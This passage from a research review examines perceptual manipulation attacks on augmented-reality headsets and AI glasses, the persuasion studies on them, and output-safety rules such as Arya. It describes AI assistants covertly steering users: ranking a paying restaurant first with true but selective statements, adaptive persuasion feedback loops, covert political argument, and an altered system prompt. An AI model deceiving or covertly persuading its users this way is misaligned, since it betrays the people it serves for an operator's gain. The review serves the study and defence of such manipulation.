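| Adds wrong information | T<sub>r</sub> ⊂ T<sub>a</sub>, and a new item contradicts the scene | A virtual arrow points left when the emergency room is to the right |

An attack can change one of three things and have one of three effects, but only seven of the nine combinations are possible. An attack on characters, by definition, keeps their number the same, so it can replace information but cannot remove or add any. Xiu and Gorlatova filmed examples in 202 real scenes and used them to test a detector called VIM-Sense.

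Their definition of added information does not cover the many false statements that contradict nothing the wearer can see. For example, a virtual "nut-free" tick over a restaurant meal is false if the food contains nuts, but the scene has no ingredient list to contradict it.

Wang and colleagues classify objects instead of information. In their terms, an injection attack adds a virtual object, and an overlay attack changes how a physical object looks. To state the difference formally, let o be any object the wearer perceives, and let r(o) be the physical object in that place, with r(o) = ∅ if nothing is there.

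- Injection: r(o) = ∅ for at least one o.
- Overlay: r(o) ≠ ∅ for every o, but at least one o differs from r(o) in its type or its attributes.

An injected object can copy something already in the room, which makes it hard to tell which one is real, or it can be something new. An overlay can make the wearer mistake one type of object for another, as when virtual flowers make a bin look like a flowerpot. An overlay can also misrepresent an attribute, such as brand or condition, while leaving the type of object recognisable.

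These categories came from workshops in which 12 researchers in security and mixed reality proposed 36 attacks, 29 of which fitted the categories. Fourteen involved new virtual objects, such as a fake exit sign during an evacuation or a "Closed" sign on a rival's shop, and ten changed attributes, for instance by adding stains to a product. In one of the three that used copies, an attacker adds virtual flames to a room where a real fire has started, so that the occupant dismisses all the flames as virtual.

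The scheme has no category for removing an object from view. If an attacker drew a flat virtual floor over a step, the wearer would perceive fewer objects than there are, which fits neither definition. Xiu and Gorlatova would class this as obscured information. Virtual items can also contradict each other, as when two navigation arrows point different ways. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2026) covers this case.

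### Four attacks on Apple Vision Pro

Wang and colleagues built one attack of each type and tried all four on 26 people recruited through a university mailing list. They told the participants that the study was an evaluation of apps for everyday tasks.

The attacker's code sat inside the app, as in the malicious-library attacks. It needed permission to read the positions of nearby objects and to draw in the scene, but not access to the camera's images. The researchers did not show how an attacker would get the code into the app. They also modelled the copied objects in advance and aligned them by hand, which a real attacker would have to automate.

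| Task | False content | What the researchers counted | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Virtual copies of three blocks | Touched at least one copy | 26 |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers on a bin, pens in a cup, fruit in a filing tray | Gave up on a job because the object seemed to be missing | Bin 22, cup 17, tray 7 |
| Shopping | Logos, patterns and slogans on identical products | Relied on the false marking when choosing | Shirt 22, notebook 23, bag 22 |
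| Walking between tasks | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | Walked around at least one | 23 |

#### Copied blocks

When a participant touched a copied block, the block vanished and a ten-second video advertisement appeared. Every participant touched at least one copy, but some did so out of curiosity or to check whether it was real. Twenty-two people (85%) mistook a copy for a real block at least once. Ten of them made the mistake twice and five made it all three times, so seeing one copy did not reliably help people recognise the next.

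Participants who triggered one advertisement took 92 seconds on average to finish the task, and those who triggered three took 123 seconds. The advertisements themselves may account for much of the difference.

#### The disguised bin

The desk app gave participants a list of jobs, such as throwing crumpled paper in the bin and pouring water into a cup. Virtual flowers made the bin look like a flowerpot, and 22 people concluded that there was no bin. The filing tray disguised as a fruit basket fooled far fewer people, because most saw that the fruit was virtual and worked out there was a container underneath.

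Eleven people could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual too, but they assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual and never considered that there might be a real object under the flowers. A virtual object can therefore hide a real one even when people recognize it as virtual, much as the virtual flames in the workshop scenario would hide a real fire.

#### False logos and prices

The shopping app showed pairs of physically identical products at different prices. The more expensive product had an attractive virtual marking, and the cheaper one had an unattractive marking. For example, one T-shirt had a Nike logo and the other had the name of a fake brand, "Abibas".

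Many participants noticed that the markings were virtual but still used them to choose. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost".

#### Virtual obstacles

The navigation app drew arrows on the floor to guide participants from one task to the next. The attack placed virtual obstacles with realistic lighting and shadows on the route. Twenty-three people walked around at least one of them, but only three thought the obstacles were real.

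The other 20 knew that the boxes were virtual. Some worried that a virtual object might be covering a real one, and others felt that a short detour was no trouble. The worry was sensible because the headset shows its wearer only a video of the room, so the virtual boxes hid the floor behind them even from people who were not deceived.

### How many people the attacks deceived

*Is It Real?* gives success rates of 85% to 100%, but these figures count different outcomes as success. The 100% comes from the block task and includes people who touched a copy just to test it. The clearest evidence of deception is that 22 people mistook a copied block for a real one. In the walking task, the attack changed the route of 88% of participants but deceived only 12%.

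The shopping results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues counted a success if the false marking clearly drove either the person's choice or their reasoning. Of the 22 people whom the shirt logos influenced, 19 favoured Nike. An attacker trying to sell the more expensive shirt would have failed with the other three. Participants also spent no real money, and the shirts differed only in logo and price, so people had little else to consider.

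The difference between influence and deception is unimportant to some attackers. Someone who wants pedestrians to avoid a rival's shop needs them to take another route, whatever they believe about the obstacle. The difference matters more when choosing a defence. Of the 23 people who avoided the boxes, 20 already knew they were virtual, so a label saying so would have given them no new information. They would have needed to know that the floor underneath was clear to walk straight through.

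Wang and colleagues also conclude that the most successful attacks were the hardest to detect. They base this on questionnaires in which participants rated the shopping and walking tasks as more plausible than the other two (about 5.5 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Participants also found the shopping and walking tasks less demanding.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If deliberate tests of the blocks are excluded, the main attack in each task affected between 85% and 88% of people, so there is hardly any difference in success to explain. Nearly everybody also recognised the virtual obstacles. People did rate those two attacks as less disruptive, which could still help an attacker, since people who have a smooth experience have little reason to stop using the app.

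### Why nobody suspected an attack

When participants noticed something odd, none of them first suspected an attack. Seven people blamed the advertisements on a bug, and seven thought the experimenters had planned them. Two others suggested commercial reasons, such as an app paid for by advertising. Nineteen people eventually worked out that touching the virtual blocks set off the advertisements, but even this did not lead them to suspect an attacker.

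The cover story probably contributed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. People testing an unfinished app in a university laboratory expect bugs and have good reason to trust whoever supplied the headset. An unexpected advertisement might arouse more suspicion at home, but most people are also used to software that malfunctions, and one participant had never realised that mixed reality could pose a security risk.

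People recognized virtual objects more reliably by touch than by sight. This fits Rosenberg's account, since sight and touch no longer agree when a hand passes through a block. However, people do not touch an obstacle they are avoiding or feel around for a bin they believe is absent. Wang and colleagues suggest marking where virtual objects come from and adding checks before people act on them.

### No control group and a young sample

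Wang and colleagues did not test anyone without the false content. They argue that the results of such a test would have been obvious, because people do not give up on a bin they can see or walk around an empty patch of floor, and they should choose each of two identical products about equally often.

The first two assumptions are reasonable, though a few people might overlook an ordinary bin while getting used to a headset. Nineteen of the 26 participants had used such devices five times or fewer, including four who had never used one.

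The assumption about shopping is doubtful because the prices differed. Most people would presumably take the cheaper of two plain shirts of the same quality, which makes the preference for Nike more striking. At least 19 of 26 people favoured the more expensive Nike shirt, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they were choosing at random. But some shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality. A control group with unmarked shirts would have separated the effect of the logo from that of the price.

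With only 26 participants, a result of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 95%. The participants were 20 to 38 years old, with an average age of 26. The attacks might work better on people with poor eyesight and less well on people who wear a headset every day. All the attacks took place within about 25 minutes, so the study cannot show whether people learn to protect themselves over weeks of use.

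### Crude overlays and unexpected sounds

Unrealistic virtual content can also cause mistakes. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, tested 21 people wearing a Meta Quest 2 headset with an extra camera taped to it. Participants first did two of the three tasks in the headset without virtual content, providing a baseline that *Is It Real?* lacks.

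In one task, participants watched a red box on an ordinary computer monitor and had to click a mouse as soon as the box turned green. Without virtual content, nobody clicked too early in 168 trials. When the headset drew a green box while the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 participants clicked. When it drew a red box just as the real one turned green, 16 reacted unusually slowly.

The virtual boxes were partly transparent and slightly out of line with the real one, so participants could see both. Under Rosenberg's conditions, such a box should not pass as part of the monitor. Still, one person kept clicking because they thought the box was real. Another was unsure whether the instructions applied to green boxes outside the screen, and some thought the virtual boxes were there to help. The researchers had deliberately not explained what virtual content might mean. The 15 early clicks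 are therefore better evidence of how people react to an ambiguous signal under time pressure than of what they believe. A driver who brakes at a false red light could cause an accident without ever deciding whether the light is real.

The attacks also slowed reactions in trials that had no false box. Participants were unusually slow in 39% of these trials in the round with attacks, compared with 6% of trials in the earlier round. Some said that ignoring the virtual boxes took extra mental effort.

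In another task, which tested memory, participants had to repeat longer and longer sequences of flashing buttons while the headset played notification sounds or a ringtone. Twelve people failed at the fourth level, compared with two in the round without added sounds. In interviews afterwards, 7 of 20 people said they had at first thought the sounds were real, including one who had wondered who was getting a call.

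In the last task, participants counted red cards in a series of virtual playing cards while a message on the real monitor told them to raise their hand. The message grew larger and brighter. Only two people responded at once, and 13 did not respond until the cards had gone. Even among the 16 people whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings, ten missed the message until then. This shows that a display can make a person miss a warning without covering it. The researchers had asked participants to count the cards, so the result does not show that anybody believed something false.

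The experiment has weaknesses. The round with attacks always followed the round without them, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Most participants were young and had a technical education, and some knew the researchers. Fourteen of the 20 people interviewed at first mistook the visual or audio attacks for glitches. Ten guessed that the odd events were a deliberate part of the study, but the attacks affected even the two who worked out its full purpose.

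### Replacing the wearer's whole view

Because a headset such as Quest 3 shows its wearer a video of the room, software with enough control could replace the entire picture. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) did this with a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings. The system switches from the camera's video to the reconstruction, changes what the wearer sees and then switches back.

None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed that anything had changed. The researchers then told them that something had been manipulated and ran the test again, but the participants still could not detect the switch.

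Wombacher and colleagues developed the method for useful purposes, such as redirected walking, in which software subtly turns the view so that people can explore a large virtual space inside a small room. An attacker could use a reconstruction to hide a step or change a warning sign, although the study did not test this. The attacker would first need a good 3D model of the place, and people or objects that had moved since the model was made could reveal that the view was a reconstruction. Participants failed to detect the switch on the second attempt, which suggests that a general warning about manipulation would not protect people against this method.

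#### Signs in a miniature city

For *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) at Duke University built a model city 90 centimetres long and asked people wearing a Quest 3 headset to drive a remote-controlled toy car through it. The headset changed the hospital's label to "hotel" and the hotel's to "clinic". It also added false stop and U-turn signs and virtual roadblocks.

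In a pilot test with three people, far too few to estimate a success rate, two did not notice the changed labels and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. The participants had no reason to doubt the labels, since they could not know which building in an unfamiliar model city was the hospital. Their situation was therefore closer to a tourist's than to that of someone in their home town. Xiu and Gorlatova planned a full user study and tests on other headsets.

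heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* points out that existing industrial devices take the information they display from various data sources. An attacker who got into one of those sources could create false labels without putting any code on the headset.

### A search-and-rescue test that measured delay

The most recent experiment sounds more relevant to false information than it is. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAESAR*, built a mixed-reality training exercise in which pairs of people search for virtual hostages while avoiding fire, gas and armed opponents. The researchers can interfere with the exercise in four ways:

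- degrading the display, for example by delaying it
- changing virtual content or the messages about it
- recording the wearer's head and eye movements
- slowing the network or the headset's processor

One of these attacks makes a dangerous virtual object display incorrect information about itself. Another draws a hazard in one place but leaves its harmful area elsewhere. Both would be good tests of how teams act on false information, but Zhu and colleagues have not yet reported trying either on people. Their study with 22 participants examined only delays and reduced frame rates.

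Teams rescued more hostages when the delay was 25 or 62 milliseconds than with no delay, and they started rescuing sooner. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the delays by prioritizing rescues.

Practice is a simpler explanation. Every team went through the five floors of the virtual building in the same order, with delays of 0, 17, 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds. Those floors had 11, 15, 30, 21 and 28 rescues with recorded times. Teams made their first rescue significantly sooner on the last three floors than on the first, whether the delay was 9 milliseconds or 62. Zhu and colleagues report no such improvement on the second floor. Participants' trust in the system rose slightly in the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have affected the results but doubt that practice alone explains them.

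The delays may also have been too short to matter. All of them were below the 70 milliseconds that Rosenberg says is enough to disturb the sense that a virtual object is real. The finding that trust did not fall is therefore weak evidence of how a team would react if it discovered that its headsets had shown false information.

### What to expect from lightweight glasses

All of these experiments on people used bulky headsets. Most AI glasses have no display, so only the results on sound could apply to them. If a ringtone from a headset can make people think that a phone is ringing, the speakers in a pair of glasses could probably do the same.

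Results that depend on physical realism are the least likely to hold for glasses with a small transparent display. To copy a block or disguise a bin, the device must track the object in three dimensions and keep the image in place as the wearer moves, which most current glasses cannot do. If the display covers only one eye, the other eye also still sees the unaltered scene.

Transparent lenses also add light to the view but cannot block light from the objects behind. A virtual flowerpot would look faint and the bin would show through, although a bright patch could still make small print unreadable. SwitchAR would not work at all, because there is no video of the room for the software to replace. People would be less likely to avoid virtual boxes if they could see an empty floor through them.

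The early clicks in Cheng and colleagues' experiment are more likely to carry over to simple display glasses, because they happened with a transparent, badly aligned box that such glasses can show. A false arrow or sudden red warning could cause a similar reaction, particularly in someone who has to decide quickly.

The shopping result could also partly carry over. Many people let a logo influence them even though they knew it was virtual, so a false rating or discount shown as plain text might influence them too. The text might even be more persuasive, because a shopper who asks the glasses about a product expects information rather than decoration. This is still a prediction, since none of these studies tested false captions on lightweight glasses.

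The limits of current hardware may not last. heise reports that Snap announced a compact consumer version of its Spectacles for 2026. The glasses can place virtual objects in the wearer's surroundings. Rosenberg expects AI to make such objects more convincing by adapting them instantly to changes in the scene. A virtual box that darkened when somebody switched off the light would lack one of the clues that participants in *Is It Real?* used to recognise the fakes.

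## Assistants designed to influence their wearers

An outsider has to get code onto a headset before they can put a virtual box in the wearer's path, but the operator can skip this step because it already controls the assistant's instructions, sources and model.

### Misleading a wearer with true sentences

An operator can mislead people without making the assistant say anything false. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town asks a pair of AI glasses, "Where can I get a good dinner near here?" Three restaurants are open, and one of them, Harbour Grill, pays the operator for each customer.

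| Restaurant | Walk | Rating | Typical main course | Value to the visitor (0 to 10) | Value of payment to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 2 minutes | 4.7 | €15 | 8 | 0 |
| The Mill | 4 minutes | 4.5 | €17 | 7 | 0 |
| Harbour Grill | 9 minutes | 4.3 | €26 | 5 | 4 |

The glasses answer, "Harbour Grill is nine minutes away on foot. It has 4.3 stars from over 900 reviews, and there's a table free now." All of this is true, but a local asked the same question would normally name the best place they knew, so the visitor assumes Harbour Grill is the best choice nearby. The visitor walks past two better restaurants and pays €11 more than they would have at Anna's.

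The assistant in this example recommends the restaurant r with the highest score:

score(r) = v(r) + λ p(r)

Here v is the value to the visitor, p is the value of the payment, and λ is the weight the operator gives to payments. When λ is 0, Anna's wins. Harbour Grill wins when λ is above 0.75, because 5 + 4λ is then more than 8. The sentences about Harbour Grill are true whatever λ is, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only someone who knows about the other two restaurants could notice the problem.

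An assistant can also steer its wearer through order, omission and timing. If the visitor asks for several options, the assistant can list Harbour Grill first, and a listener can't skim ahead to the others. It can mention that Anna's is often noisy and leave out that Harbour Grill's kitchen closes in 20 minutes. A proactive assistant can wait until the visitor is hungry and close to Harbour Grill's door before speaking. If the operator intends the false impression, this is disinformation even though it contains no false sentence.

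The same thing could happen with more serious subjects. A forum post about much more capable systems, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, includes the hunch that persuasion often works by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. One experiment gives this some support. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot gave some participants a favourable view of social media and others a balanced account of its pros and cons.

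People who heard the favourable version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of a group to the 57th percentile. About 0.10 standard deviations of the effect remained three weeks later. The chatbot may have exaggerated as well as left things out, so the result does not measure omission alone.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

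Rosenberg, whose account of why people accept virtual objects appears in the previous section, is more worried about assistants that watch how people react. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes a process with four steps:

1. The system tries to influence a person.
2. It senses the person's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to be more persuasive.
4. It repeats these steps until it gets as close as it can to its goal.

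Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, compares it with the setting and turns the heating up or down. In simple notation:

e = r − y, and u = C(e)

In a house, r is the temperature the owner wants, y is the measured temperature, e is the difference between them, and C is the thermostat's rule for choosing an action, u. When the system controls a person, r is the outcome a sponsor has paid for, such as a decision to buy a certain car. The system estimates y from the person's words, voice and behaviour, and u is whatever the assistant says next.

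Human salespeople do this too, but Rosenberg thinks an AI system would do it better because it could notice reactions too faint for a person to see and remember for years which arguments worked on each customer. The customer would learn nothing about the system, since it could present itself as somebody new each time.

In a guest article for VentureBeat, Rosenberg argues that this makes wearable assistants different from tools. A tool amplifies what a person puts into it, while a wearable assistant also takes in what the person does and feeds advice back into their thinking. Because most of the advice is useful, the wearer may not notice when the assistant switches from helping them to selling them something.

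#### Advertisements that look like part of the scene

Rosenberg expects two new forms of advertising. One is virtual product placement, in which an advertisement blends into the wearer's surroundings. For example, a sports fan might see a passer-by wearing their favourite team's shirt, with an advertisement on it for a bar a few streets away. Other people on the same street would see a different advertisement or none.

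A virtual spokesperson is a simulated character who talks on a sponsor's behalf. Rosenberg imagines someone in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While this person is looking elsewhere, the glasses add a realistic couple at the next table. The couple chat until the system detects that the wearer is listening, perhaps from a slight smile, and then start to praise a car they have just bought. If the wearer pays more attention when the couple mention the engine, they talk about performance. The wearer thinks the couple are ordinary customers and never learns that the system is adapting their conversation to the wearer's facial expressions.

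Operators could also hide things from wearers. Rosenberg suggests that a city might have glasses show a construction fence in place of a homeless encampment, or that a shop might put virtual barriers in front of products it would rather not sell.

Most AI glasses have no display, so they could not do any of this. A spoken version of the loop needs only a microphone and a speaker, but sensing the wearer's reaction would be harder than in the coffeehouse because an outward-facing camera cannot see the wearer smile. The assistant could still judge the reaction from the wearer's tone of voice, and their location would often be enough. If the visitor did not go to Harbour Grill, the assistant could try a different sentence the next evening.

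#### A prediction from an inventor

Rosenberg has firsthand knowledge of this technology. He runs a company, Unanimous AI, and filed a patent application on conversational advertising in 2005. But he argues about what could happen and has not measured how such a system affects its wearers.

Influencing a wearer is also harder than the comparison with a thermostat suggests. A thermostat has an accurate thermometer and a heater that always warms the room, whereas an assistant would have to guess the wearer's beliefs from indirect signs, and its arguments can put people off as well as persuade them.

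### Comfort, and who controls the assistant

*AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (Crawford, 2024) focuses less on sensing than on comfort. People give a friendly assistant access to their calendar, their friends and their movements because it seems to be on their side. It becomes so convenient that questioning it seems absurd. Users choose what to ask, but the company has already chosen the training data, the design and the commercial aims.

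If Crawford is right, an operator doesn't need a feedback loop to influence a wearer. The visitor looking for dinner trusts the glasses, asks one question and acts on the answer. Crawford's essay contains no measurements either, but the simplest glasses on sale could already do what it describes.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) see the same conflict of interest in AI agents that act for people online. They call agents run by the big search, social media and shopping companies "platform agents", and would prefer "agent advocates" that users control. For this to work, people would need access to computing power and good models that the platforms do not own. A wearer with such an assistant could set λ to zero, but the assistant might still rely on a restaurant guide that sells its top rankings.

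Adaptive persuasion may not be so powerful. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI, including messages tailored to the individual and interactive conversations. All four changed people's attitudes, but tailoring and interaction, which Rosenberg's loop depends on, added little to the effect of one generic message. The AI had no access to a person's voice, face or location, and tailoring that used them might work better.

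Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is nowhere near being able to swing elections by mass persuasion, and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

AI can persuade people who sit down to talk with it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Some models were more persuasive than others, so an operator can change how persuasive an assistant is just by choosing a different model.

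*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

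| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still beat them.

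#### Why the AI won

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

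Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

Rosenberg lists seven advantages that an AI persuader would have over a person. These results best support one of them, the ability to produce more facts than anyone could check in time. They give less support to another, the ability to read emotions, because the AI in this experiment won without seeing a face or hearing a voice. It could adapt to what people typed, but the experiment did not measure how much that helped.

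An earpiece would lose much of the advantage of giving long answers. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few wearers would listen for that long. With shorter answers, an assistant might be no more persuasive than a champion debater, though that is still far more persuasive than most people a wearer meets. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and they note that people may be more or less persuasive in person than in text.

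#### From opinions to money

The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

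Most of the effects faded. In a later survey, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The fading is reassuring about lasting political beliefs but less so about purchases, because a restaurant or car dealer only needs customers to stay persuaded until they pay.

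### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a persuasive conversation, but Velez and colleagues wanted to know how much an assistant could influence people who were using it for other things. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks to get to know it.

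For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the issue.

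| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point change could easily be zero. The change in attitude, measured by combining answers to three questions, is barely statistically significant.

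#### Why the covert arguments did so little

After five weeks, the chatbot had brought up basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never saw an argument. People rarely talked to the chatbot about politics. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many openings later saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. A couple of sentences in the middle of a conversation about something else may be a weak way to change somebody's mind.

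Timing may also make the difference between the two methods look larger than it is. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opportunity to see one in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, since these people may differ from the others. Even so, the result suggests covert influence may be stronger at first and fade quickly.

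#### Whether users would leave

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that manipulated its users would therefore risk losing them.

That risk looks small in the study's own data. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and used it about as often throughout the eight weeks. Switching assistants is also harder for someone who has bought a pair of glasses than for someone who can open another chatbot in a new tab.

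### How a worn assistant would differ

Neither experiment used a worn device that could see the person's situation. Participants in the first typed on a computer or phone. The chatbot in the second had an optional voice mode, but its only information about people came from what they told it and what it found online. So the results can't show how much a pair of glasses would influence its wearer, and there are reasons to expect both more and less influence than the experiments found.

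AI glasses would have more opportunities to influence people than the covert chatbot, which had to wait for someone to mention money or work. Every shop, menu and product the wearer looks at could be an opportunity, and a proactive assistant could start the conversation. There would be far more opportunities for commercial influence than for political influence, because people eat and shop every day.

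The wearer would also have less reason to resist. The visitor has no opinion about three unfamiliar restaurants, whereas someone who opposes basic income already has a view that the chatbot must overcome. The visitor may consult only the glasses, and decides within minutes. The 1-point change therefore probably understates how much an assistant could influence small purchases.

On the other hand, spoken answers are short, and wearers can see some things for themselves. The visitor may notice that Anna's is full of happy customers. After a few disappointing dinners, they may also stop asking the glasses for advice, although a single visit to a town gives them little chance to learn that the advice is bad.

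Research on AI selling is at an early stage. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested an assistant that promoted sponsored e-books. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI can persuade people to buy things. It covered one kind of product and one shopping session, with randomly chosen sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues expect that matching products to each customer could have a stronger effect. Glasses that detect where wearers are and what they are looking at would make that matching easier.

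Glasses would also make manipulation harder to discover. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly. An answer from glasses also depends on the photograph, the location and what the assistant has stored about the wearer, so an auditor who asked the same question from an office would not hear what the wearer heard.

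### What companies have done so far

There is no confirmed case of an operator selling influence over the answers that AI glasses give. Meta has taken the smaller step of using conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, according to UploadVR, so someone who talks about hiking may later see an ad for boots. Meta says it excludes conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics.

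This affects which advertisements people see but not the assistant's answers. However, it is Meta's first way to earn money from its glasses after selling them, since they have no app store like the one on its Quest headsets. It also gives Meta a reason to want people to talk about things they might buy.

The market research firm EMARKETER expects advertisers to use prompts based on where the wearer is looking, as well as branded directions and translations. A brand that paid for a translation service might not want it to make a rival's menu sound appealing.

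#### Talking toys

Some AI toys sold as an alternative to screens already direct children to apps, videos and subscription content, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews children's media. It also warns that toys designed to make children emotionally attached give families a reason to keep paying.

Political influence has appeared in toys too. In December 2025, NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* described reporters' tests of Miiloo, a cheap soft toy from the Chinese company Miriat. When the reporters asked whether Taiwan was a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China". It also scolded them for asking why President Xi Jinping looked like Winnie the Pooh, a joke that China censors. Of the five toys tested, Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content* describes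 only Miiloo as repeating Chinese government positions.

Miiloo called the Chinese government's position on Taiwan an established fact, and a small child would not know that anyone disagrees. It is unclear who was responsible for that answer. NBC News thought the toy's answers indicated that somebody had programmed it to reflect Communist Party values. The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* instead attributes the official messages in some of these toys to DeepSeek, the Chinese model they run on. In that case, a toymaker could spread government positions unintentionally by choosing a cheap model.

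#### One change, many users

The clearest example of an operator's instructions affecting many people at once involved a chatbot, not a worn device. In May 2025, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Velez and colleagues report that it did so in conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

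The change reached users everywhere without anyone installing anything, and a similar change to an assistant on glasses could spread just as quickly. But people noticed the original change almost immediately because the answers were so strange. If someone at a company had instead raised the weight on restaurant payments from 0.7 to 0.8, the visitor would have heard only two ordinary sentences about Harbour Grill.

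## Automatic checks on what the device shows or says

A visitor who hears two plausible sentences about Harbour Grill has little chance of checking them on the spot. The device could do some of the checking itself, before or shortly after it presents the information. Fixed rules can quickly and predictably control where virtual objects appear, but they cannot test whether a statement is true. A second AI model can judge meaning, but it takes several seconds and makes many mistakes.

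### Rules about where virtual objects may appear

Microsoft's early guidelines for HoloLens told developers not to cover too much of the wearer's view, but the headset did not enforce this. In *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (2017), Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues argued that the operating system should enforce such guidelines, and they built a prototype called Arya to show how.

Under Arya, apps request objects, such as an arrow or a virtual cat, instead of drawing directly on the display. Arya controls how those objects appear. Separate software finds people, cars and road signs in the camera's picture and sends Arya their positions.

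Every rule consists of a condition and an action. The rule that protects pedestrians and road signs is:

if an object covers a pedestrian or a road sign, set its opacity to 0

Lebeck and colleagues adapted one rule from the city of Portland's guidance on trees that block street signs. It makes virtual objects that block the signs invisible by setting their opacity to 0. Other rules keep exit signs visible, hide text messages while a car is moving and confine advertisements to real billboards.

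It would not be enough to apply the pedestrian rule when an app creates or moves an object, because a pedestrian can walk behind a virtual billboard that has not moved. Arya therefore checks the rule again for every frame it displays. If several rules limit the same object, the strictest one applies:

opacity = min(o<sub>app</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>)

Here o<sub>app</sub> is the opacity the app asked for, and the other values are the limits set by the rules. With limits of 50% and 30%, the object's opacity can be at most 30%. Rules can only make objects less intrusive or remove them, so a faulty or malicious rule cannot add anything to the view, though it could still hide a genuine warning.

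The checks take little computing time. With 500 moving objects, the pedestrian rule reduced the frame rate from 51.4 to 49.0 frames per second. However, Lebeck and colleagues ran their tests in simulated scenes, where Arya always had the exact position of every pedestrian. A real camera system will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and the rule has no effect when that happens.

Arya's rules would also restrict a malicious library inside a legitimate app, because they apply to every object, whichever code created it. A rule against covering ingredient lists could stop a virtual box from hiding the word "hazelnuts", if the device could recognise an ingredient list. But a green tick beside the packet covers nothing, so it would break no rule. Lebeck and colleagues acknowledge that Arya limits when and where content appears, but not what it is. Wang and colleagues note that their false logos and copied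 blocks exploit this gap.

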